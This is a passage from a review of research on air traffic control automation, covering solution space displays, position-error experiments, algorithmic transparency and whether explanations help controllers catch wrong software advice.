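However, the diagram assumes that every aircraft keeps its present course and speed, and it tests one clearance at a time. It does not show whether A can turn back towards its route ten minutes later. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) compares the diagram with a display that covers more of the plan by shading the places on the map where a single extra waypoint would cause a conflict, either on the way out or on the way back. This display allows only one extra waypoint, which may be inefficient when several aircraft are in the way.

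A version of the diagram, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD), has been in service at Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre since March 2024 (TU Delft, 2024). The centre's previous software pointed out possible conflicts but left controllers to work out the solutions. LORD shows which actions are safe and which are not, and the controller still chooses. Controllers who use it to find their own solutions could check a proposal against a display they already know.

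### How a position error creates a false gap

Radar supplies the aircraft positions on the controller's screen. The solution space diagram also needs information such as each aircraft's speed limits and destination, some of which must come from data the aircraft broadcasts over a system called ADS-B. Field studies disagree about how accurate the broadcast positions are. Some found them good enough to replace radar, while others, published between 2006 and 2013, found differences from radar of up to 7.5 nautical miles. Delayed messages, missed updates and a crowded radio frequency caused most of these errors, which usually placed the aircraft too far forward or back along its track.

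In a hypothetical example, aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying north, both at 480 knots and at the same level. They are 40 miles apart and will collide in about three and a half minutes if nobody acts. With correct data, the diagram for A would shade every heading within 14 degrees of A's present course.

If B's broadcast position lags 7.5 miles behind its true one, the software calculates that B will reach the crossing point late and pass behind A. The shading shifts to cover headings from about 1 to 26 degrees right, so A's present course, which leads to a collision, looks clear. If a third aircraft blocks all headings more than 14 degrees to the left, the diagram shows a gap about 15 degrees wide between two shaded areas, and every heading in it is unsafe. An algorithm using the same data might well propose a 5-degree left turn, which the screen would show taking A past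 B at 7.3 miles when the actual distance would be 1.7 miles.

The controller's only clue is a mismatch between the diagram and the radar. A triangle in the diagram opens towards the aircraft that causes it, but in this example it points about 7 degrees away from where radar shows B. This may be easy to spot in light traffic. With a dozen aircraft and overlapping triangles, the controller must first work out which triangle belongs to which aircraft. The mismatch also shrinks with distance, and beyond about 50 miles it is too small for a person to see.

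### Sixteen people and a faulty sensor

In an experiment published in 2017, Clark Borst and colleagues tested whether people could catch this error. The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology who knew the diagram well but had no professional experience of air traffic control. All could open the diagram for any aircraft. Half also had explicit means-ends links. With these links, hovering over an aircraft highlighted its triangle, and clicking on a triangle highlighted its aircraft.

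Each participant supervised four measured scenarios, two with orderly traffic streams and two with complex traffic. Each had about 11 aircraft in the sector at a time and included four advisories, either to resolve a conflict or to clear an aircraft towards its exit point. The participant had 30 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. If they did neither, the system carried it out, an arrangement known as management by exception. The simulation ran at three times normal speed, so the aircraft flew for 90 simulated seconds during the 30 seconds allowed for a decision.

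In one orderly and one complex scenario, a single aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its true one, which made three of the four advisories wrong. The experimenters had warned participants that position errors could occur and had demonstrated two in training. They had also told participants that a computer generated the advisories, but had scripted them so that everyone received the same ones at the same moment. Participants thought aloud so that the experimenters could record who identified the faulty aircraft and its error.

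In complex traffic, the group with explicit links diagnosed the fault significantly more often. But the links did not significantly change how often participants accepted or rejected advisories. Both groups accepted most of the correct advisories and many of the wrong ones. Only three of the 16 participants rejected nearly all the wrong advisories, and two accepted all of them.

People who had found the fault still accepted advice that depended on it because accepting let them take control of the aircraft. The simulator let participants steer an aircraft only after it had received an advisory. Nobody let an advisory expire, and ten of the 16 participants answered quickly to take over the aircraft, then solved the problem their own way. Rejecting would also have unlocked the aircraft, but the "accept" button was above the "reject" button, which may have influenced their choice.

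A second reason was that some participants misdiagnosed the fault. They thought the faulty aircraft was displaced sideways from its track, when it was really further ahead. If so, the advice would have been inefficient but not unsafe, so they accepted it and then adjusted the aircraft's course. These adjustments led to more corrections later because the participants had not found the real fault.

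The experimenters had expected the links to produce faster answers and fewer inspections of the diagrams. But in the orderly scenario with a fault, the group with links took longer to respond and opened more diagrams. It also chose speed changes more often than the other group, apparently because the links revealed more ways to solve each problem. A supervisor who can see every safe action has more reasons to disagree with the proposed one. Some of that disagreement would be useful, but replacing sound proposals is also risky.

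The evidence for better diagnosis is thin. Each group had only eight people, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) in a study that made many comparisons, though it does fit Burns's finding about integrated displays. The button presses are clearer evidence that people can accept advice for reasons other than having checked it and found it right. Controllers in a working control centre would have less reason to accept advice as a way to gain control, because they can steer any aircraft at any time. But anyone who judges an approval step by counting acceptances and rejections could miss both the errors that supervisors noticed and the ones they did not.

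### Relevant aircraft and whole plans

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked professional controllers to think aloud while watching Project Bluebird's two agents, the rule-based Hawk and the optimising Falcon, run a simulated sector. For a selected aircraft, the screen marked the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that limit what the agent can safely and efficiently do with the selected one. A scrolling list showed the clearances each agent had issued.

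The markings let controllers find faults in an agent's reasoning. Hawk had marked an aircraft with the callsign TomJet as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers objected that "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing." At that rate, the faster aircraft gains one mile every five minutes. Hawk was too cautious, and if the display had shown only its clearances, the controllers might not have known why it had acted.

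The controllers still could not understand why Hawk kept another aircraft on assigned headings when that aircraft could have resumed its own navigation. Hawk plans only its next clearance, so the screen had no later steps to show. The controllers had to infer from Hawk's past clearances whether it was acting as though it had a plan.

Falcon has full plans, which the screen drew as lines. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon looks for its most efficient route and identifies the aircraft that interfere with it. It then adds the aircraft that interfere with those and optimises the whole group together, so one arrival can change the plans for many flights. Controllers valued seeing Falcon's plans, but Falcon had more to show than the other agent and was harder to check. One controller said of the display that "it is a lot to interpret".

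Seeing more did not always increase the controllers' trust. One controller described a growing negativity towards an agent after it twice failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Losing trust is a good outcome if the agent performs poorly, because the display is meant to help the controller decide when to trust it. Both agents often fell short of the controllers' standards.

Procter and colleagues call these findings preliminary. The controllers watched the agents with no deadline and no duty to approve anything, so the study cannot show how many errors they would catch during live traffic. Relevance markings also depend on which aircraft the agent selects. If it wrongly leaves one out, the controller has to notice a missing circle. The solution space diagram avoids this weakness because it shades a zone for every nearby aircraft, whether or not the algorithm took it into account.

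### How much of the algorithm to show

Research on drone traffic has examined most closely how much of an algorithm's working a supervisor needs to see. There may be too many drones near an airport for a person to direct individually, so software would plan their routes and a supervisor would watch for danger to crewed aircraft. *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) divides what a display could show into operational and engineering information. Operational information covers the proposed route, its purpose and its expected results, such as how close the drone will come to an airliner. Engineering information covers how the algorithm found the route, including the alternatives it explored and how it scored each one. Constraints such as battery range and no-fly areas belong to both.

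Zou and Borst asked 12 licensed controllers and 12 drone experts to rate 20 such items of information. In one scenario, a medical drone had to cross the path of an aircraft about to land at Rotterdam. In another, several drones had to cross at once, and in a third, the software failed to find a route. Both groups rated operational information clearly higher than engineering information. One controller wrote, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful." The software's inner workings scored higher when it had failed, but more than a quarter of the controllers would never display them.

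The form of the information also mattered to participants. They rated a plain display of wind speed and direction low. Zou and Borst suggest showing the areas where wind would make it unsafe for a drone to fly. Drone experts liked seeing the probability that separation would be lost, but controllers were doubtful. One said that a low probability does not indicate how dangerous the situation is. The controllers wanted to know where separation would be lost and how large the loss would be.

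The survey respondents gave opinions about still pictures and had no traffic to control. Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, followed the survey with an experiment in which people supervised moving traffic under time pressure. The most useful item was the closest point of approach, which shows where and how near a drone and a crewed aircraft will pass. When routing failed, operators looked for changed constraints and details of the algorithm's search to help them decide what to do next. A display of the paths the algorithm had tried could point them to areas that were probably free of conflicts.

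Supervisors may still need to understand the algorithm. In *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, Zou and Borst (2025) showed 40 non-experts between one and six layers of a route-finding algorithm's workings. With more layers, people understood the algorithm better and were more confident. But some layers confused them when the algorithm did something unexpected, which is when a supervisor would most want an explanation. In *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, Berning (2021) found a similar gain among ten participants who saw a rerouting algorithm's constraints drawn over the ecological display. Berning froze the traffic, so participants could study each situation without aircraft moving closer together.

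Both studies measured whether people understood the algorithm's choices. Approval requires a different skill, noticing when a choice is wrong for the current traffic. A controller could fully understand why the software turned A to the left and still not know that B's position was wrong by 7.5 miles. Knowing how an algorithm works probably helps most in training, where supervisors can learn which situations it handles badly.

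Designers can also make the algorithm fit the display. Zou and colleagues built a route planner that searches the same kind of conflict-free space that a solution space display shows to a controller. The fastest version found a route in a Dutch sector in 3.69 milliseconds on average. At that speed, a controller could test a doubtful proposal much more quickly by trying a different route for an aircraft and seeing the result at once. The researchers have not yet tested whether controllers find the planner's routes easier to judge.

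### The cost of clutter

Each item on the screen draws some of the controller's attention away from the others. This is how some pilots in Olson's review missed an error on a page crowded with similar numbers. Showing everything needed for a check can therefore make the check less likely to succeed.

Bakker, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with the Dutch air traffic control organisation, LVNL, in *Design and Evaluation of a Visual Interface for an Approach Control Merging Task*. Controllers in the small sector south of Amsterdam must merge streams of arriving aircraft at a single point. When a controller selects an aircraft, the new display colours the places where it could turn directly towards that point. Places are red if the aircraft would arrive less than 5 miles from another, amber if it would arrive 5 to 7 miles away, and green if it would arrive more than 7 miles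 ahead. The designers left places uncoloured if the aircraft would arrive more than 7 miles behind, to save space on the screen.

Two working controllers tried the display and were positive about it. One saw the main benefit as "spending less time checking and checking again" whether traffic would develop as expected. Both worried about clutter. They least liked a line showing how another aircraft will move relative to the selected one, which drew the comment "too abstract".

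But that line can show conflicts that the colours don't. The colours show only how far apart the aircraft will be at the merging point, and two aircraft can come too close before they reach it. Bakker and colleagues give an example in which the colours show a usable slot between two arrivals, but the line shows that separation would be lost before the aircraft could turn into it. If LVNL removed the line to tidy the screen, the slot would still look usable, but controllers would have no warning of the conflict.

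In a later test, eight people who had taken a five-day air traffic control course used the display. More of their aircraft reached the merging point at the right altitude, and they needed fewer clearances in the more complex scenarios. The researchers had told them to rely on the display instead of experience, so the result is weak evidence of how professionals would use it.

A display can reduce clutter by hiding most of the detail until the controller asks for it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach for Mallard, another Bluebird agent. For training and testing, a full display would replay each conflict, the strategy the agent chose and the changes to the plan. Controllers handling live traffic would see only the planned paths, the points where the agent is due to act, clearances ready for review, and conflict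 alerts with suggested solutions. They could call up the reasoning behind any of these. Mallard also simulates 15 minutes of radio failure before it accepts a plan, which automates one of the checks that a hurried controller is most likely to skip. Kent and colleagues have not yet tested either display with controllers.

Hiding the agent's reasoning seems reasonable, because controllers in the drone survey had little use for it in normal traffic. Hiding the margin or a fault in the data is riskier, because a controller who suspects nothing has no reason to ask about them, so both should always be visible. Participants in Borst's experiment had to find a 7.5-mile mismatch between radar and broadcast positions by eye, but software can compare the two positions for every aircraft, mark any that disagree and hold back proposals that rely on those positions. This would add almost nothing to the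 screen in normal operation, but it would not catch an error that affected both sources.

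## Whether simple explanations change what supervisors approve

A controller with about a minute to judge a proposed turn may not have time to study a solution space diagram. Designers offer simple explanations as a quicker alternative. Each gives a short reason for one output, such as a line of text, a circled aircraft or a coloured map. Designers hope that controllers who see the reason will approve more good proposals and fewer bad ones. Experiments have mostly examined whether controllers prefer explained proposals, and have seldom included a bad proposal.

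### One turn, six presentations

Suppose aircraft A and B are again flying straight at each other, with a third aircraft, C, to A's left. The software proposes turning A 20 degrees to the right, and could present the proposal in any of these ways.

| Presentation | What the controller sees | What the controller can check |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | "Turn A right 20 degrees" | Whether the turn fits the controller's own picture of the traffic |
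| One-line reason | "Meets B in 5 minutes at 35,000 feet. Turn gives 8 miles" | Whether B will be at that level, and whether 8 miles is a sensible margin |
| Highlighted cause | A circle around B | Whether the software is reacting to the right aircraft |
| Coloured map | Green where A could fly, red where it would come too close to another aircraft | Whether a different turn would work, and how long this one can wait |
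| Contrast | "Not left: A would pass 3 miles from C" | Whether the objection to a left turn is true |
| Feature weights | Bars giving B's position 45 percent, A's heading 30 and A's speed 25 | Which inputs influenced the software |

The one-line reason is useful because it contains facts that the controller can check. If the controller has just told B to descend but has not yet entered the new level in the system, "at 35,000 feet" immediately reveals the error. The instruction alone would not reveal it, and neither would a reason such as "safest available route", because nothing on the radar could contradict it.

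Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, recommend that explanations for air traffic controllers (ATCOs) compare the chosen option with an alternative, because people usually want to know why one was chosen over the other. But the software has to guess which alternative the controller has in mind. Explaining why it rejected a left turn doesn't help a controller who was considering a climb.

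The chart of feature weights is the hardest to use. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, built one for a simulated aircraft that had to fly around a circular no-fly zone. At each step their software could turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keep it on the same heading, and it had learned by trial and error to estimate the future reward of each choice. Each bar shows how much the estimate for the best choice, Q<sub>max</sub>, would change if one input, s, such as the aircraft's heading, changed slightly. The bar's height is the size of the gradient ∂Q<sub>max</sub>/∂s.

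The no-fly zone had the tallest bars when the aircraft was close to it. A tall bar means only that the estimate is sensitive to the zone's position, and a badly trained agent about to enter the zone could produce the same bar, so the chart is less reassuring than it looks. The calculation uses only the estimate for the best choice, so the chart cannot show why the software chose left over right. Mehmeti and colleagues demonstrated the chart on a sample flight and did not test it on controllers.

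Controllers have judged similar charts in ARTIMATION, a European research project. Three standard methods produced the charts, which had bars for the factors that lengthened or shortened a predicted take-off delay. Fennedy and colleagues report that the controllers preferred one method but criticised all three, because the charts did not show why the selected factors mattered to their work.

### Acceptance, understanding, trust and correct rejection

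Researchers who test explanations often measure one outcome and draw conclusions about another. Acceptance is whether the supervisor approves the software's proposal, understanding is whether the supervisor knows why the software made it, and trust is whether the supervisor is willing to depend on the software. Correct rejection is refusing a wrong proposal, which is the purpose of an approval step.

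*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. A single score that combines the two can hide what an explanation changed. If an explanation raises a supervisor's acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice by 10 percentage points, under-reliance falls while over-reliance rises, and the combined score may not show either change.

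| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted, out of 900 | 720 | 810 |
| Wrong proposals accepted, out of 100 | 60 | 70 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 760 | 840 |

The supervisor now decides correctly 84 percent of the time instead of 76, but also approves ten more wrong proposals. The supervisor is no better at telling sound proposals from wrong ones, and scores higher only because they approve more proposals and most of the proposals were sound.

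Accepting more wrong proposals along with more sound ones can still be worthwhile if it stops supervisors replacing sound proposals with dangerous ones. At the earlier rate of one dangerous substitute in 500, accepting 90 more sound proposals prevents about 0.2 dangerous clearances, far too few to offset accepting ten more wrong proposals. The two effects cancel out when about one proposal in 500 is wrong. If the algorithm is wrong less often than that, an explanation that merely persuades would make the airspace safer. But the gain would come from supervisors interfering less, so a regulator should not count it as better supervision.

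### More explanation, no clear effect

MAHALO, another European project, tested explanations on 34 controllers. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, analysed the results from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled the routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. They could accept the heading or change it, and in Sweden they could also reject it.

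The proposals came in three kinds. Personal advice was modelled on the controller's own earlier solutions, group advice on the typical solution of all the controllers, and optimised advice did not account for their preferences. Each kind appeared with three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a solution space diagram, and the highest also added text giving the reason and the intended passing distance. Each controller saw all nine combinations in two different conflicts, for a total of 18 runs.

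The level of explanation had no significant main effect on any measure. The kind of advice had some significant main effects, but they were inconsistent. In one Italian scenario the controllers agreed most with the optimised advice, and in one Swedish scenario they agreed with it least.

Controllers mostly understood the proposals without help. In one Swedish scenario, the middle half of the ratings for personal advice fell between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale when only the line was showing. For optimised advice, the middle half fell between 3.8 and 6 with the line alone and between 3 and 5.3 with everything on the screen, although follow-up tests found no significant differences. A professional can usually see the reason for a turn when only two aircraft are involved, and these controllers saw the same two conflicts nine times each. Explanations did not significantly change response times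 either. The only clear difference in response times was that Swedish controllers answered personal advice faster than group advice in one scenario.

In some cases, controllers were less accepting of advice that came with more explanation. The explanation showed how far apart the software's solution would keep the aircraft, which controllers could compare with the distance they usually kept. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation showing, controllers whose usual passing distance was close to the optimised advice typically left the distance unchanged, while those whose usual distance was further from it changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles.

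Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help the controller make an informed decision, and that better understanding need not increase acceptance. That aim is sensible, but their experiment cannot show whether explanations achieve it, because it varied whose preferences the advice matched, not whether the advice was safe. In the Italian scenario, a controller who changes a planned margin of 7.7 miles is mostly expressing a preference, since the minimum is 5. The researchers also analysed the two countries' results separately, with 18 people in one group and 14 in the other, so they could have missed a modest effect of explanation.

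### Heat maps, storyboards and brain signals

The ARTIMATION project tested more elaborate displays on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to leave for their first control centre. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes the three displays, which all showed the output of a genetic algorithm. The algorithm generated many sets of flight paths, then over many rounds kept mostly the best and recombined them. It scored each set by how long any conflicts lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many turns they made.

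- The "black box" display showed the chosen paths, the order of the turns and the smallest distance between the aircraft, without a reason.
- The heat map added the paths the algorithm had explored, in green where they kept the aircraft apart and in red where they did not.
- The storyboard showed the solution as a timeline, with a less efficient alternative and the last solution that would still work if the controller delayed.

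The heat map records what the algorithm tried, although it looks like a map of safe airspace. A safe path that the algorithm never explored would not appear in green. Where green and red overlap, an aircraft can pass only if another aircraft changes course enough, which is hard to work out from the colours alone.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposal for 30 to 60 seconds and then drew the solution they would use. They rated the plain display as more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) or the storyboard (p < 0.001), and said they understood it better than the storyboard. Their trust did not differ significantly between displays. All 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three preferred the heat map and one preferred the storyboard. Several participants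 worried that the heat map would hide other information on the radar, and that the storyboard would take so much attention that they would lose track of other traffic.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the project's data, reports that participants were more willing to use the heat map than the plain display (p = 0.048). Hurter and colleagues had combined the same two questionnaire items, from what appear to be the same 21 people, and found the opposite. Cartocci and colleagues also say that the experts favoured the plain display in interviews. Until someone reconciles the two analyses, neither is good evidence that controllers prefer heat maps.

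The second analysis also estimated mental workload from the ratio of two brain rhythms, recorded with electrodes on the scalp. The estimate was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), though the difference was small compared with the variation between people. It may have been lower because the map made the proposal easier to follow, or because participants checked the proposal less. The analysis included no measures of speed, accuracy or errors that could separate these explanations.

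### Pilots who trusted more and checked less

A NASA experiment recorded how often people checked the information behind a software recommendation. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground dispatchers and choose diversion airports for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. Software recommended a runway for each aircraft. In one set of runs, the pilots saw only the recommendation and basic facts about the runway. In a second set, they also saw the probability of landing at the first attempt, for example 55 percent, and in a third they saw written reasons as well. In every run, they could open the weather broadcasts and approach charts behind the recommendation.

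The pilots' trust rose with the amount of explanation. They opened the broadcasts or charts for 62 to 65 percent of the recommendations shown without a probability, and for 28 to 44 percent of those shown with one. Adding written reasons made almost no further difference to how often they checked.

According to the paper's abstract, pilots agreed with the software more often when it explained more, but the results section reports no statistically significant effect. Agreement was already between 73 and 95 percent, which left little room for it to rise. The way the pilots reached their decisions did change, which agreement rates alone would not show.

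Some of that change was sensible. A dispatcher with six aircraft cannot investigate everything, and the probabilities helped the pilots decide what to investigate. When the software rated a diversion as low-risk, they explored other options about 37 percent of the time, down from 74 percent without the rating. When it rated the diversion as high-risk, they kept looking for a better option more than three-quarters of the time.

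Dividing attention this way is safe only if the probability is right, and the experiment included no wrong probabilities. In service, the software might give a 90 percent chance of landing based on an outdated weather report. A pilot could catch the mistake by opening the current broadcast. But at the rates in the experiment, pilots would look at the underlying information for only about a third of such low-risk recommendations, compared with nearly two-thirds if the software gave no probability.

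### When controllers want a reason

Spanish controllers in TAPAS, a third European project, wanted little explanation during live work. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe three days of simulated traffic in two of Madrid's en-route sectors. Software listed the conflicts predicted for the next ten minutes and ranked possible clearances, without describing how it had arrived at them.

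The controllers said this was enough, and that they could have managed with less. They mainly needed the callsigns, the time to the conflict, the closest distance, the best clearance and the point where the aircraft should return to its planned route. They wanted to see one proposal by default, with others available if they looked for them. Most said that, in the short time available, more information would not necessarily have improved on their own experience. They valued seeing what a clearance would lead to more than reading why the software had chosen it.

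These controllers tended to accept clearances they disagreed with if the clearances solved the conflict, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how they judged the advice. TAPAS also included runs in which the software malfunctioned while issuing clearances on its own. The controllers noticed every time and took over. That is encouraging, but the project did not compare different explanations in those runs, and Valle and colleagues had expected well-trained controllers to succeed. The participants feared that years of monitoring would erode the skills they had used to recover.

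TAPAS gave much fuller explanations, including a decision tree for each flight's delay, to the staff who balance traffic against capacity a day in advance. They had more time, yet they too thought much of the detail belonged in training and certification. Such staff already depend on a Eurocontrol algorithm that allocates delays without explanation, and they trust it because it works. CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* quotes the project's coordinator, José Manuel Cordero, as saying that beyond some point users "simply have to trust the underlying logic". That may be reasonable for delays, but in conflict resolution a supervisor who trusts the logic still has to check whether it fits the traffic.

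Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries and had them imagine a busy sector in which software proposes turning one aircraft and changing another's flight level. For each of 11 goals, the controllers said whether they would need an explanation.

| Goal | Controllers who needed an explanation, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 |
| Justifying a decision to a manager | 7 |
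| Learning from the software | 6 |
| Working out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the software | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 on request |
| Acting on advice that matches their own view | 1, on request |

The controllers most wanted explanations for the tasks they considered least important. They ranked ensuring safety near the top of the 11 goals, with a median rank of 1.5, and writing reports near the bottom, with a median rank of 9.25. With only eight controllers, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. The interviews involved no traffic, so the controllers were describing what they expected to want, and they might change their minds after a shift with real conflicts.

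Five of the eight saw no use for an explanation when they doubted the system. One said that distrust would make any explanation "likely to be met with skepticism". Designers may therefore struggle to win over doubtful users by giving reasons.

Skipping the explanation when the advice matches one's own view saves time and is usually harmless, except when the controller and the software make the same error. If neither has registered B's descent from 35,000 feet, the software will recommend the same unnecessary turn that the controller has in mind. An explanation that gave B's level might have prompted the controller to check it, but a controller who already agrees with the advice is unlikely to ask for one.

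### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Few of the controller studies included wrong advice, so the evidence on over-reliance comes mostly from other kinds of work. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations for advice from an AI system that combines several types of data. Explanations raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people were no better at spotting errors, overriding wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them. That difference could easily be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a fair-sized drop to a small rise. The pattern is close to the one in the hypothetical table, where the score improves because people follow more of the advice and most of it is right.

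The same experiment also split the advice into a separate prediction for each type of data to let people see more. This measurably reduced how often they overrode wrong advice.

People given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic, according to earlier findings cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). The paper proposes showing explanations only when the user's trust is low, to correct unwarranted doubt without encouraging people who already accept too much. A control room would need to measure trust from moment to moment to do this, and five of Fennedy's eight controllers said an explanation would not help at such times.

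*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is the best counter-example. Its participants answered reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT) with AI advice that was sometimes wrong.

| What participants saw | Agreed with correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
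| The answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On LSAT questions, the language model's explanations helped people both accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, which persuasion alone could not do. This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to test the argument, so a reader can find an error by checking the steps of the explanation. To check an explanation of a turn, a controller has to look outside the text to verify the positions and intentions of the aircraft it mentions.

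The AI in that experiment was also often wrong. The accuracy figures imply that it was right only about 60 percent of the time, so participants had good reason to read critically. Controllers supervising a reliable algorithm would see hundreds of sound explanations for each bad one. Even with the best explanations, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) pooled experiments on classification tasks and found that people did better with explained AI support, but that the explanations were not the main cause. The type of explanation hardly mattered. Classification tasks differ considerably from monitoring a busy radar screen, but the result is a reason not to assume that the benefit of good advice comes from the explanation given with it.

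Fluent explanations are a more pressing problem when language models write them. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on realistic exchanges between controllers and pilots. After seeing a worked transcript, eight of the nine produced wording closer to a human controller's, but their scores for reply quality did not improve. The paper's central finding is that models "often sound like controllers without making correct decisions". It recommends keeping them out of the control loop and using them to draft routine messages or support training. The study did not test whether controllers could catch the models' mistakes, but a hurried listener might take professional phrasing as a sign of competence.

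Research on plant operators has a further gap. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They were split into four groups with different levels of support, and only the best-supported group had an AI adviser. This design can test whether the adviser helps, but not the effect of its explanations. Testing that would require giving two groups the same advice, some of it wrong, and showing the reasons to only one group.

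### Where a short reason helps

The case for simple explanations is strongest when they point the controller to something they can check. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 12-word line takes three seconds and a 60-word paragraph takes 15, a quarter of the minute available. A circle around B requires almost no reading and saves the controller from having to search for it. The controllers in Fennedy's interviews asked for something similar, a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant traffic or shows a few keywords, which need not be in perfect English.

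Short reasons also help people diagnose a faulty algorithm. In the study by Procter and colleagues, markings on the relevant aircraft revealed that Hawk was needlessly cautious about an aircraft slowly overtaking another. A developer can fix a fault that specific, and controllers can learn to doubt later proposals involving a slow overtake. This is probably the best evidence that a simple explanation can improve judgement, although the controllers were not asked to approve anything.

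Training allows time for explanations that would be too slow on shift. ARTIMATION's participants thought all three displays could be useful for trainees, who could learn how the algorithm works from the more detailed displays and then use the plain one on shift. In TAPAS, users stopped consulting the explanations once they understood the software's approach. Two ARTIMATION participants warned against starting too early, since trainees might copy the algorithm's strategy before developing their own. They would then have no independent solution to compare with its proposals.

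Explanations are also useful after the event. An investigator who knows only that the software proposed a right turn cannot tell whether it used the wrong level for B or applied a poor rule to the right level. The controllers in Fennedy's interviews wanted the reasons attached to radar playback, which shows the traffic as it was at the time. Some also saw a personal benefit, and one said that "AI could write it in a way that protects me".

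An investigator should be cautious about a report that uses the software's explanation to account for a controller's approval. The explanation gives the software's reason for the proposal, but the controller may have approved it for a different reason or without reading the explanation. If the system writes the report afterwards, it can make a hasty approval look carefully reasoned. A more useful record would store what was on the screen, when the controller opened the explanation and how long passed before the approval. Controllers would then describe in their own words what they had checked.

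## Whether the algorithm works to the controller's standards

Controllers often judge a proposed turn by comparing it with the turn they would have made. In MAHALO, some controllers changed the software's passing distance when it differed from their usual one, and most of Fennedy's interviewees wanted no explanation for advice they already agreed with. The comparison can be made within a minute, but it can mislead, because a proposal that differs from the controller's plan may be wrong or may differ only because controllers have different habits.

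### Several sound answers to one conflict

When two aircraft at the same level are on course to meet at a right angle, the controller can keep them apart by turning either one behind the other, turning one in front, or turning both slightly. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports that controllers often turn one aircraft behind the other because they then hardly need to watch the pair again, while some turn both slightly so that the two flights share the delay. An algorithm that minimises distance or fuel may produce a different solution.

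Strategic conformance is the degree to which an algorithm's solution, and the reasoning behind it, match those of the individual supervisor. Researchers can compare solutions directly, but they have to infer the reasoning, since controllers struggle to explain why a solution seemed obvious. In practice, researchers record which aircraft the controller moved, whether by heading or speed, and in which direction. A proposal is a match if it agrees with the controller's own solution on all three.

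### Sixteen controllers and their own past solutions

In MUFASA, an earlier European project, Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested whether a match between the software's advice and a controller's own solutions affects approval. They had no algorithm that could imitate an individual controller, so they replayed each controller's past solutions and presented them as the software's advice.

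The 16 participants came from the Shannon control centre in Ireland. Twelve were active en-route controllers, three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one worked in a tower. They first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenes, which ran at four times normal speed with every aircraft at the same level. Two weeks later, they saw the same scenes again, rotated and with the waypoints renamed. This time, software appeared to propose a new heading or speed, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the proposals were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays as their own.

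| | Own past solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average time to answer | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of proposals in the busier scenes and 57.0 percent in the quieter ones. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. A high acceptance rate could therefore mean either that the software suits its users or that they are too busy to check it.

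The researchers found no difference between runs that used management by consent and runs that used management by exception. Controllers nearly always answered well before the 15 seconds ran out, so the default action rarely took effect.

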